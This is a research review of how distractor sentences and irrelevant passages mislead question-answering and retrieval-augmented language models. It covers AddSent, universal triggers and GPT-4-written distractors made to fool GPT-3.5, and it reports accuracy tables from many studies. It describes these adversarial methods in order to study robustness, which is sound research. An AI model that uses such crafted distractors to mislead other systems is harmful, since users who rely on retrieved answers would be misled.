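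An added sentence failed when it lacked a word that the model did rely on. Three of their examples, built on two questions of eleven words each, show that a plain word count misses this:

| Subject of the question | Added sentence | Question words it contains | QCLO | Misled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV | "After Champ Bowl XXV, Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean." | after, Bowl, the, place, of | 5/11 | Yes |
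| Victoria's rank in Australia by gross state product | "According to net state product, Adelaide ranks 7 in New Zealand." | according, to, state, product, in | 5/11 | No |
| The same question about Victoria | "According to net state product, Adelaide ranked 7 in Australia." | the same five and Australia | 6/11 | Yes |

The first two sentences share the same proportion of words with their questions, but only the first worked. "Australia" had high attribution, and putting it back was enough to change the model's answer.

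A larger count of 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly on the original paragraph supports the pattern. The added sentence misled the model on 508 of them. The attempts worked 37% of the time when the sentence lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution, and 60% of the time when it contained all of them. The gap is substantial, but many sentences succeeded without one of these words or failed despite having them all.

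This is partial matching, because the model accepted a sentence that fitted the parts of the question it relied on, even when the rest of the question showed that the sentence was about something else. Partial matching doesn't require the model to search for a long unbroken run of the question's words, as the simplest form of surface copying would. Attribution also doesn't show whether the model matched a word's spelling or its meaning.

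In the repaired sentences, topical relatedness rises with overlap, because restoring "Australia" adds a shared word and also makes the sentence about the right country. In three of the five repairs that Mudrakarta and colleagues list, the new sentence also moved to the start of the paragraph.

### Partial matching without an added sentence

In *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rondeau and Hazen (2018) found similar behaviour on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs. One question asked for the first *Doctor Who* story released as an LP. The right answer was *Doctor Who and the Pescatons*, but all six models they studied gave the same wrong answer, which came from an earlier sentence and had more of the question's words around it.

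A question counted as easy if all six models answered it exactly. Each feature that might separate easy questions from the rest was scored by the probability that it ranks a random easy question above a random other one, where 0.5 is chance. Readability scored 0.53. The number of question words within ten words of the right answer scored 0.60, and combining it with features such as answer type raised the score to 0.71. Easy questions were also less common in paragraphs with more names of the same type as the answer.

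From these results they inferred a strategy in which a model identifies the type of answer the question requires, finds every candidate of that type, and returns the one with the most question words nearby. They doubt that the models literally followed these steps, and 0.71 leaves much unexplained. Still, the strategy would make a model vulnerable to AddSent, whose sentences contain a false answer of the expected type surrounded by words from the question.

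Cao and colleagues tested which words mattered by editing the sentence that contained the right answer. Removing the ordinary content words it shared with the question lowered BERT's F1 by 16.7 points, but removing the shared names lowered it by only 4.2. Keeping only the answer and the shared content words lowered it by 1.8, and the best of several random word orderings scored slightly above the original. BERT apparently needed the shared content words but could usually answer correctly without the names or the grammar.

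A SQuAD paragraph usually concerns one main subject, so a model in training rarely needs to check which entity a fact is about. This may explain why AddSent worked so often by swapping a name. Jia and Liang found a changed name in 75 of the 100 failures they read.

A model that has to account for every part of the question should be better at resisting these sentences. Chen and Durrett built one in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020). It pairs each phrase of the question with a phrase in the paragraph and adds up the scores of the pairs. It scored 50.5 on the AddSent items, against 39.2 for a standard BERT model, but about three points lower than BERT on ordinary questions. Many errors remained, because a pair can score well without being a true match. In their example, the wrong answer requires pairing "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl". If the model does that because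 it represents the two games as similar, the error looks more like semantic confusion than copying.

### The longhorns team

By 2022 people had also reversed the test by writing new questions for a fixed paragraph. At a workshop that year, teams competed to write 100 questions that people could answer and a current extractive model could not. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry, on which the model had a provisional error rate of 62%.

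One of their easiest and most successful methods was to phrase a question like the part of the paragraph that mentioned a rival entity. One paragraph described how the Grand Ole Opry, a Nashville radio show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted the show on June 13, 1935. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", which appeared next to the matching day and month, although the show was still at the Hillsboro.

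The competing entity had to be of the type the question asked for, such as another person for a "who" question. The team was most successful at causing wrong answers when the paragraph named many entities of that type and the correct one was not the most prominent. A "who" question was much more likely to be answered incorrectly when the paragraph named ten people than when it named one.

Two nonsense questions suggest that the model can choose an answer from matching wording alone or from matching answer type alone. A garbled question about Tweedledum and Tweedledee repeated part of a paragraph on a computer game that the BBC had revived online, and the model returned the words next to the repeated part. The team also asked who won a 1997 Golden Globe and gave the model a paragraph about the Texas colonizer Stephen Austin. The model confidently named Austin, although the paragraph had almost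 nothing to do with the question beyond mentioning a person.

These observations come from specialists trying to win a contest, and the team calls some of them anecdotal. The specialists chose paragraphs that suited their methods and often combined a rival entity with arithmetic or reasoning about dates. The Opry question, for instance, requires the model to work out where the show was between two moves. The 62% therefore doesn't measure the harm from rival entities alone.

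### Distractors written by a language model

Researchers later used language models to write these sentences. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) prompted GPT-4 to change one important detail of a question and then write a sentence that answered the changed question, reusing many of its words. For a question about when the V&A museum received the Talbot Hughes collection, one such sentence was "In 1998, the V&A received the Picasso collection."

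GPT-4 also lengthened some distractors, reworded the sentence with the right answer so that it shared fewer words with the question, and moved the answer away from the nearest question word. The researchers kept the versions that most misled GPT-3.5 and checked by hand that the original answer was still correct. On the edited SQuAD items, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 80.5 to 44.0 and GPT-4's from 87.4 to 69.8.

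Some of that loss is unrelated to matching words. In a control, GPT-4 extended the paragraph and rephrased the sentence containing the answer without trying to mislead. The share of its replies that contained the right answer still fell from 95.9% to 85.8%. The misleading edits lowered it to 75.7%, about twice the drop.

An experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo tested the edits separately and together. The model's replies contained the right answer 81.8% of the time on the original text, 72.2% with a basic distractor, 78.5% with only the answer's sentence edited, and 58.5% with the full set of edits. The full set lowered the rate by 23 points, more than the 13 points from adding the two separate losses, as we would expect if the distractor and the answer's sentence compete. But the full set also included longer distractors, which could explain some of the difference.

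Levy and colleagues also report how often GPT-4's wrong answer came from the distractor, but their figure of 16.7% is ambiguous. It could be a share of all the questions, in which case most of the errors came from the distractor, or a share of the errors alone.

Later tests still found losses, though smaller ones. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 7.2 F1 points when two fake paragraphs laid out an alternative chain of reasoning, and 14.1 points when there were four. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports substantially lower scores on adversarial question sets, including Jia and Liang's, than on ordinary SQuAD. In *Sieve and Sage*, an adversarial passage cut accuracy on medical questions from 35.1% to 24.6%.

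### Shared words and a false answer together

Two experiments from this period come close to separating the effect of the question's wording from that of the candidate answer. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, fixed a false answer in advance and searched for surrounding words that would make a model give it for any paragraph. When "donald trump" was inserted among words such as "how", "who" and "did", BiDAF gave that answer to 48.3% of "who" questions. The name alone succeeded far less often, so the other words contributed to the effect. But those words were the same for every question of a given type, and they signalled that the answer should be a person without repeating what the particular question was about.

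Cao and colleagues' attack replaces the keywords in the answer's sentence with synonyms and adds a copy of the sentence that keeps the original keywords but changes the names and the answer. BERT scored 50.9 under the full attack and 67.7 without the added copy. It scored 68.9 when the copy kept the right answer, but this doesn't establish that matching text is harmless without a false answer, because a model that took its answer from the copy would still have been right.

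Every sentence AddSent produces repeats words from the question and supplies a false answer. Jia and Liang did not test sentences that keep the altered question's wording but give no answer, such as "Someone designed the lighthouse at Port Averly", or sentences that give the same false answer in different words, such as "The plans for the Averly light are Jeff Dean's work". The fall from 75.4 to 36.4 could therefore come from the shared words, the false answer, or the combination of the two.

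## Experiments with different kinds of irrelevant passage

From 2024, researchers working on retrieval-augmented generation began testing whole passages instead of added sentences. They compared types such as random passages, passages on the question's subject, and passages that name a rival to the correct answer. They seldom counted the words a passage shared with the question, but several papers include enough example passages for a reader to do so.

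### Random passages and related ones

*Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), a short account of the experiments in *The Power of Noise*, reports Llama2's accuracy when it was given the gold passage along with passages that the retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Adding one such passage lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%, which was most of the total drop. Accuracy was 38.0% with four and stayed between 37% and 41% as more were added, up to eighteen.

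Another experiment used the passages the retriever returned, which might not include a gold passage. Adding fifteen random Wikipedia passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. The researchers suggested that random text helps the model focus on the right information. But with one retrieved passage, adding a single random passage lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 13.1%, and accuracy rose above 16.2% only with eight or more random passages.

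In two 2025 papers that share authors with the original, Amiraz and colleagues and Cuconasu and colleagues (the latter writing on positional bias) summarise this finding more mildly, as random passages doing no harm. Fewer refusals may also explain part of the gain. Mazuryk and colleagues found that many of Llama2's errors were refusals, so if random passages made the model refuse less often, its accuracy could rise even if it read the passages no better.

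Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, compared random and related passages on GPT-4o-mini and on open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They retrieved five passages for each question, inserted a sixth, and counted how many correct answers survived:

RAD = 100 × (answers correct before and after) / (answers correct before)

RAD stands for "robustness under additional document". The extra passage was a random one, the one the retriever ranked sixth, or one written by a language model about a similar fact. For "Who got the first nobel prize in physics?", the language model's passage described Jesse Douglas receiving the first Fields Medal.

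One set of results covers seven models on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. When the retrieved passages contained the answer, the models lost 12% of their correct answers on average after the written passage was added, and 5% after a random passage was added. When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, the correct response was "unanswerable". The models stopped giving that response in 34% of cases after a written passage was added and 15% after a random one was. RAD excludes any question that the extra passage helps with, so these losses aren't net changes in accuracy.

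Related passages were clearly worse than random ones, but Park and Lee did not measure overlap. The opening sentence about Jesse Douglas shares only "the", "first" and "in" with the question. If that example is typical, the written passages harmed answers without repeating much of the question.

Only one of two errors on ordinary retrieved passages fits the lexical-overlap prediction. Asked for the largest city in Ohio, a model answered "Cincinnati" after reading that Cincinnati is "the third-largest city in Ohio", which repeats the question almost word for word. For the Nobel question, a model named Yuval Katzenelson, a teenager whom one passage called "the first prize winner" of a 2012 contest. It did so even though another passage, which said that Werner Heisenberg "received the Nobel Prize in Physics", matched a longer run of the question's words.

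Park and Lee traced wrong names to their source only for passages that contradicted the correct answer. When they inserted a passage with a similar but false answer, 12% to 33% of previously correct answers on Natural Questions changed to the false one, depending on the model. Another 5% to 11% changed to something else.

### Three levels of relatedness

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, graded relatedness in three steps. Their example question is "In what city was Julius Erving born?", and the wrong answer is Baltimore at every level:

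- **Unrelated:** a passage about Charles Bonaparte, a politician who lived in Baltimore.
- **Partly related:** a paragraph on Erving, a basketball player, that omits his birthplace, followed by an encyclopedia's introduction to Baltimore.
- **Related:** a passage in which GPT-4 Turbo connected Erving with Baltimore, for instance through a memorable game there. The instructions forbade it to state or hint that Erving was or wasn't born in the city.

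The researchers first recorded each model's answer from memory. They then showed the model one passage and three options: its earlier answer, the wrong city, and "I'm not sure". The table lists the shares of wrong-city answers, then those of "I'm not sure", on PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata.

| Model | Wrong city: unrelated | Wrong city: partly related | Wrong city: related | Not sure: unrelated | Not sure: partly related | Not sure: related |
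|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 72.3% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The three stronger models chose the wrong city most often when given related passages. Much of the increase comes from the models answering more often instead of responding "I'm not sure". With those responses excluded, GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong-city rate still rises across the three levels, from 20% to 25% to 31%, but by less. Gemini Pro's rate does not rise (21%, 14% and 19%), so related passages increased its wrong-city answers only by making it answer more often.

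Wu and colleagues measured similarity with Contriever, a dense retriever, and the scores rose across the three levels. Related passages scored about as high as the best match from Wikipedia. Topic, wording and the strength of the link to Baltimore could therefore all have increased together. Equal scores at all three levels would have partly isolated the effect of topic.

In the Erving example, the partly related passage contains six of the question's seven words and the related passages contain five or six, so question-context overlap (QCLO) hardly changes between these two levels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong-city rate nevertheless more than doubled, from 10.0% to 22.5%. If this example is typical, the number of shared words can't explain that increase.

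The position of the shared words might still matter. In two of the three versions of the related passage, Bonaparte "was born in Baltimore", which puts the wrong city right beside words from the question. A model that copies from matching text could then answer "Baltimore", but a count of shared words over the whole passage doesn't measure how close those words are to the wrong answer.

Some errors looked more like bad inference than copying. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked who founded Åkerö Castle and told to think step by step, it reasoned that Carl Gustaf Wrangel had helped develop many Swedish castles and concluded that he founded this one. Without the instruction to think step by step, it gave its remembered answer, Axel Oxenstierna.

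Giving the model a list of answers to choose from also inflates the error rates. In a test with three related passages and one that supported the model's own answer, Llama2-7B gave the wrong entity 42.4% of the time when it chose from a list and 14.1% of the time when it wrote an answer without one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 5.5% and 2.7%.

### The distracting-effect score

Amiraz and colleagues replaced such levels with a continuous score, the distracting effect. For a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, it is the probability that the model does not give "NO-RESPONSE", the reply that signals abstention:

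DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

They calculated this from the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model never wrote an answer. This method takes little compute, but it does not record which entity the model would have named. The model could even have recalled the correct one from memory.

Amiraz and colleagues reply that they compare only passages for the same question, where memory should raise every score equally. That may not always hold, because a passage about the right song could help a model recall the right film when a passage about other songs might not.

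*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorts by type the errors Qwen2.5-3B made when it had the gold passage, a breakdown the score doesn't give. Wrong entities made up 8% of the errors, refusals 7%, and irrelevant statements 73%. In one wrong-entity answer, the model named Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. It took the name from the gold passage itself, much like the model that answered "Han Solo".

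The main experiment covered 4,700 questions from four sets (Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQA) and seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Amiraz and colleagues discarded any passage that contained or implied the correct answer. They retrieved some of the rest with a dense retriever, with and without a reranker. They also built an "answer-skewed" retriever, which subtracts the vector of the correct answer **a** from that of the question before it searches:

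**q**′ = **q** − λ**a**

The search looks for passages that are close to the question but far from the answer. The experiments used λ = 1. At λ = 2, the search drifted away from the question's subject, and the average distracting effect was only 0.08.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other passages, which covered a related topic or gave a wrong answer that was hypothetical, denied or hedged. Of these, passages with hedged wrong answers, such as "The Pyramids may have been built via" a sloping embankment, had the highest average distracting effect, and related-topic passages had the lowest. A related topic alone therefore did not make a passage very distracting. The types of passage probably also differ in wording, which the study did not measure.

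Ordinary retrieval with reranking produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method found or wrote a more distracting one. The seven models mostly agreed on which passages were more distracting, so the effect depends largely on the passage. It also depends on how well a model follows instructions. Falcon-3-3B had very high distraction scores partly because it often answered when it should have abstained.

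To test whether the score predicts real errors, Amiraz and colleagues put one distractor beside the gold passage on Natural Questions. Weak distractors scored below 0.2 and hard ones above 0.8. They tried both passage orders and averaged the results.

| Model | Gold alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
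| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.5 points with weak distractors and 6.7 points with hard ones. The score identifies harmful passages, but the table doesn't show why they are harmful. Hard and weak distractors could differ in topic, wording, the names they contain, or all three.

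### Shared words in four pairs of passages

For each of four questions, the paper prints a passage that misled a model and one that did not. In the film example from the first section, the misleading passage tied *Smokey and the Bandit II* to "On the Road Again", and the harmless one named films for other Willie Nelson songs. The misleading passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Abstaining was the right response because the misleading passage states outright that the claim about the film is false.

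The next table adds a count of the question's distinct words that each passage contains.

| Question | Model | Misleading passage: QCLO | DE | Harmless passage: QCLO | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What movie has the song on the road again? | Falcon-3-3B | 5/8 | 1.00 | 4/8 | 0.34 |
| When did One Piece first air on cartoon network? | Llama-3.2-3B | 5/9 | 1.00 | 4/9 | 0.00 |
| When was the first airbag put in a car? | Qwen-2.5-7B | 6/9 | 1.00 | 3/9 | 0.00 |
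| Who started roses are red violets are blue? | Llama-3.1-8B | 0/7 | 0.98 | 3/7 | 0.02 |

In the film example, the two passages share almost the same number of words with the question, but the misleading passage matches five in a row ("song On The Road Again"), while the harmless one never matches two in a row. However, only the misleading passage offers a candidate answer for that song, so the effect of the wording still can't be separated from the effect of the candidate.

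The pair about *One Piece*, a Japanese cartoon, has the same problem. The misleading passage gives a date when a later English version ran "on Cartoon Network". The harmless one is about broadcasters in Asia and never mentions the channel. In the airbag pair, the misleading passage describes a 1987 Porsche as the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard, and the harmless one gives patent dates.

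The rhyme is the exception. The misleading passage contains none of the question's words. It refers to "this famous poem" and traces early verses about flowers to the French poet Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B also had the gold passage, but it answered with medieval French poetry and Ronsard. The harmless passage repeats "Roses Are Red" and names two people who composed a song with that title, but the model still correctly answered Edmund Spenser.

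Copying from text that matches the question can't explain the Ronsard answer, because no matching text appeared beside the name. The model must have connected the poem in the passage with the rhyme in the question. This is a single case, and results differed for other models. The Ronsard passage scored only 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B, and the passage about the song scored 0.85 for Falcon-3-7B. Researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of error is.

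### Retrievers that match words and retrievers that match vectors

The later study by Cuconasu and colleagues offers indirect evidence about word overlap, because it compared BM25, which matches words, with BGE, a dense retriever. BM25's passages distracted Qwen 2.5 7B less than BGE's did. The study gave gold passages a distraction score of zero, and BGE returned more of them, so BGE's irrelevant passages were probably even more distracting on average than its curves suggest.

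If shared words were the main cause of distraction, BM25 should have returned more distracting passages than the dense retriever. The comparison is loose because dense retrievers also rank literal matches higher, and the study did not count the words that either retriever's passages shared with the question.

One study measured how much a distractor's position matters. A set of five passages with one hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36% to 44% when that distractor came first or last, and 28% to 34% when it was in the middle. With the gold passage first and only weak distractors after it, accuracy was 80.8%. A hard distractor in third place lowered accuracy to 75.1%, and one in last place, next to the question, to 72.9%. A comparison of two kinds of passage that doesn't control for position could show a difference of this size that is due to position rather than wording.

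### Swapped names, negations and changed subjects

*Sieve and Sage* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it builds three kinds of distractor from one sentence stating the correct answer. The entity-swapped version replaces the answer with a plausible alternative. The negated version keeps the correct name but negates the statement. The subject-shifted version changes both the subject and the answer. For example, a language model might turn a sentence saying that Iowa State's football coach came from Ohio into one about a Minnesota State player from Nebraska. The model then expands each sentence into a full passage.

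An appendix reports how often a language model without extra training answered correctly in each case. The last row pools the five sets, weighting each by its number of questions.

| Question set | Questions | No distractor | Entity-swapped | Subject-shifted | Negated | No supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-google | 30 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| NQ-wiki | 327 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.0% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
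| WebQ | 264 | 24.2% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 46.2% | 0.8% |
| RealtimeQA | 25 | 24.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| MedQA | 57 | 35.1% | 22.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% | 14.0% |
| Pooled | 703 | 28.9% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 50.4% | 1.8% |

Entity-swapped passages, which kept the question's subject and most of its wording, reduced the number of correct answers from 203 to 155. Subject-shifted passages, which changed both, reduced it to 179, about half as large a drop. The exception was NQ-google, where the difference was two questions.

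This fits both the paper's remark that models rely on lexical overlap and an explanation based on semantic confusion, because changing the subject also removes shared words. In another example from the paper, a question about when the United States cut off trade with Cuba leads to a sentence about South Korea importing from Africa, which shares no words with the question. An entity-swapped passage also makes a false claim about the exact subject of the question, so a model that reads it correctly still has to choose between conflicting passages.

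The remark was about the negated passages, which raised accuracy to 50.4%. The paper offers two explanations, shared words and remembered knowledge. Remembered knowledge seems the weaker explanation, because the model answered only 13 of the 703 questions correctly when the supporting passage was missing. It may have memorized more answers than that and still answered from the other passages, but there is little evidence of this.

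A simpler explanation is that a model that overlooks the denial gets an extra chance to find the correct name, whether by matching words or by recognising the subject. To distinguish word matching from subject recognition, a study would need negated passages that describe the same fact in different words.

Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap between passages that keep the question's subject and passages that change it. They wrote true statements about another entity, time or place, and false statements about the exact case in the question, both containing the same wrong answer. The six models gave that answer 75.4% of the time when shown only the false statement, compared with 29.3% when shown only the true one.

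For questions about minimum wages, the statements came from fixed templates, so the two kinds differ in little more than a year or a state. A mechanism that only counted matching words would hardly distinguish them, but one that gave special weight to the year or the state could, much as the model studied by Mudrakarta and colleagues gave special weight to "Australia". The reported rates also average over other kinds of question, where the wording varies more.

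### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* tested some larger ones on chemistry questions and counted how often a repeated search settled on a similar but irrelevant family of compounds. The rate was 24.2% for Mistral Large, 21.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, 19.1% for GPT-4o and 18.6% for DeepSeek R1. The study identified these cases by the type of compound in the retrieved text. Similar compounds tend to have similar names, so the rates could reflect similarity in meaning or in wording.

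*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 noisy passages for 47 scientific questions. Both models scored well on the official leaderboard, but they answered mostly from what they had learned in training rather than from the passages. A model that largely ignores its passages has fewer chances to copy a wrong name from them, but the evaluation measured how well the passages supported the answers and did not count wrong names.

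Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help word some of the statements, and used both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the finished questions. They tested neither of these models, only six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. None of these 2026 studies varies how many words a distractor shares with the question while keeping the distractor's subject and candidate answer the same.

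## Which of two conflicting passages the model follows

Some experiments give a model two passages that support different answers to the same question, so the answer shows which passage the model followed. For the question "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", one passage might credit Ines Calloway and the other Tobias Renn. A model that answers "Renn" has almost certainly followed the second passage, unless it would have given that name from memory.

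Both passages in this design name a candidate answer, a feature that most distractor experiments don't control for. Researchers can then check whether the model tends to follow the passage that is closer to the question. However, like the entity-swapped passages in *Sieve and Sage*, the wrong passage usually makes a false claim about the question's exact subject, so a model that follows it may not be showing semantic confusion.

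Such conflicts are common in real searches. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 unambiguous questions. Annotators found more than one possible answer in the results for about 25% of the questions, and the answers mostly differed in a name, time or place. Two results counted as conflicting if a person reading each one alone would answer differently, so the count includes some cases where a passage was about a similar fact rather than the same one.

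### Generated passages against retrieved ones

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* set passages written by a language model against passages from Wikipedia. It built its pairs in three steps:

1. For each question from Natural Questions or TriviaQA, a retriever supplied its top-ranked Wikipedia passage, and a language model wrote a background passage of similar length.
2. The model under test answered the question with each passage separately. The study kept the question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, which makes it likely that the answer came from there.
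3. Of these questions, the study kept those for which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

About a fifth of the questions passed these filters. The model then answered them again with both passages in the prompt.

On the 763 Natural Questions items where only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-4 answered 17.7% correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly when given that passage alone. When only the generated passage was right, it scored 91.3%. GPT-3.5 and two Llama2 models showed the same pattern, scoring between 15% and 22% when the retrieved passage was the right one.

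The study summarises the preference in a score called DiffGR:

DiffGR = (*g* − *r*) / (*g* + *r*)

Here *g* is the share of final answers that match the model's answer from the generated passage alone, and *r* is the share that match its answer from the retrieved passage alone. The score runs from −1, when the model always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, when it always follows the generated one. For GPT-4 on the 763 items, *g* was 0.738 and *r* was 0.174, so DiffGR was 0.564 / 0.912 = 0.62. A perfect reader would have scored −1 on these items. The other 8.8% of GPT-4's answers matched neither passage's answer and don't affect the score.

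GPT-4's preference for generated passages was partly justified when it had written them itself, because they were right in 59% of the Natural Questions conflicts. But GPT-4 also favoured passages by Llama2-7b, a much weaker model, even though those passages were right in only 27% of their conflicts with retrieved ones. In a subset where only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-4 followed Llama2-7b's passage 62% of the time and the retrieved one 26% of the time.

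### Memory, similarity and completeness

Agreement with what the model already believes explains little of its preference for generated passages. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested this by selecting questions where the model's remembered answer matched neither passage's answer. On those questions, GPT-4's DiffGR fell only from 0.62 to 0.56, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.66 to 0.68.

Familiarity with a style of writing could still affect which passage the model follows. On these selected questions, Llama2-13b had a DiffGR of 0.58 with its own passages and 0.57 with those of the related Llama2-7b, but only about 0.40 with passages by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Models may process text from related models more easily, whatever words that text shares with the question.

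The study's main explanation is that the generated passages were more similar to the question. The researchers scored each sentence separately and kept the highest score, which is why their Jaccard values are so high for passages of about 100 words. They then calculated a similarity gap for each pair:

gap = (*s*_gen − *s*_ret) / (*s*_gen + *s*_ret)

For example, the average Jaccard values of 0.37 and 0.18 give a gap of (0.37 − 0.18) / (0.37 + 0.18) = 0.35. The researchers ranked the pairs by this gap and divided them into five equal groups. The preference for generated passages was generally stronger in the groups with larger gaps.

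This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers tried to vary similarity directly and failed. The five groups may therefore also differ in other properties that tend to accompany similarity.

Passages from BM25, which ranks by shared words, competed no better with generated passages than other passages did, though they should have if shared words decide the choice. Llama2-7b's DiffGR was 0.51 with BM25 passages, 0.50 with passages from the dense retriever Contriever, and 0.47 with gold passages that people had chosen. However, each figure comes from a different set of questions, and the study doesn't report how many words the BM25 passages shared with those questions.

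Completeness had a clearer effect. The retrieved passages often began or ended mid-sentence, whereas the language models had written short, finished texts. The researchers had the models write longer texts and cut them to about 100 words, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They compared both cut versions with the short, finished texts on questions where all three had similar BERTScores. The table gives DiffGR on Natural Questions items where only the retrieved passage was right.

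| Generated passage | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Complete text | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Cut anywhere | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Cutting the text weakened the preference by about a third for GPT-3.5 and by more than half for Llama2-13b. Shared wording can't explain the change for GPT-3.5, because average Jaccard similarity stayed between 0.173 and 0.177 across the three versions. On TriviaQA, the effect was again large for Llama2-13b but small for GPT-3.5. The matching was loose, since it allowed BERTScores to differ by up to 0.05, which is more than the average difference between generated and retrieved passages. The researchers report the same conclusions when they lowered the limit to 0.005.

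Even the cut passages won more often than the retrieved ones, so completeness is only part of the explanation.

### When the closer match is also the clearer answer

In one of the study's examples, the question was which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was being built. The passage GPT-3.5 wrote began, "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi." The retrieved passage described the capital as "first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s". The correct answer was Rawalpindi, but GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi".

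Surface copying predicts this kind of wrong-entity answer. The sentence about Karachi contains nine of the question's fourteen distinct words, right next to the name, while the retrieved excerpt contains four. But the sentence also answers the question outright. A reader can get "Rawalpindi" from the retrieved excerpt only by inferring that the capital is what moved and matching "the early 60s" to the dates in the question. Someone with no other information could reasonably trust the explicit statement.

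*Blinded by Generated Contexts* similarly reports that passages with high similarity to the question tended to repeat its phrasing and support an answer directly, while those with low similarity often required the reader to recognise synonyms or draw inferences. A preference for similar passages can also produce correct answers. When asked for the most successful British solo artist in the USA, GPT-3.5 followed a generated passage that named Elton John in almost the same words as the question. The retrieved passage was a distractor that described Jay Sean as the most successful male British *urban* artist in US chart history at the time.

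A model that copies the name beside matching text and a model that chooses the most explicit answer would make many of the same choices. To tell them apart, a study could ask who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery and provide two sentences that are equally explicit but worded differently, such as "Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery" and "The plans for the Port Ellery light are Ines Calloway's work". The copying model should answer "Renn", while the other should show no preference for either sentence. Swapping the two names in half of the trials would balance out any preference for one name.

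An explicit statement isn't always a good reason to trust a passage. In another pair, the generated passage states that the Allies called Germany's Siegfried Line of the First World War the "Westwall", but it dates the line's construction to between 1936 and 1940, after that war, so a careful reader could reject it.

### Edits to web pages

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) edited passages to test for causation, not just correlation. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, contains contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with extracts from web pages on each side. A model received one extract for "yes" and one for "no", with instructions to answer only from the text provided.

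They measured each extract's success by its win rate:

win rate = trials in which the model gives the extract's answer / all trials with that extract

Each extract was paired with at least five extracts supporting the opposite answer, and each pair was tested in both orders. For example, a "yes" extract paired with six "no" extracts would have twelve trials, and nine "yes" answers would give it a win rate of 0.75.

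An extract's embedding similarity to the question correlated strongly with its win rate for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, whose sample had only 38 extracts, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. The length of the longest word sequence shared with the question had a weaker positive correlation with win rate. Readability and the number of different words had no correlation with it. The researchers had already discarded extracts with low embedding similarity, and the narrower range probably weakened the correlations.

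They then edited the "yes" extracts and compared the effect with that of a control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. The next table shows how the edits changed the win rate relative to the control, and the average length of the longest word sequence that the edited extract shared with the question.

| Edit | Longest shared sequence, in words | Win rate against the control |
|---|---|---|
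| Put the question itself at the start, introduced as the text's subject | 6.89 | Higher |
| Rewrite the text to be more relevant | 5.08 | Higher |
| Add one sentence that makes the answer obvious | 3.64 | Higher |
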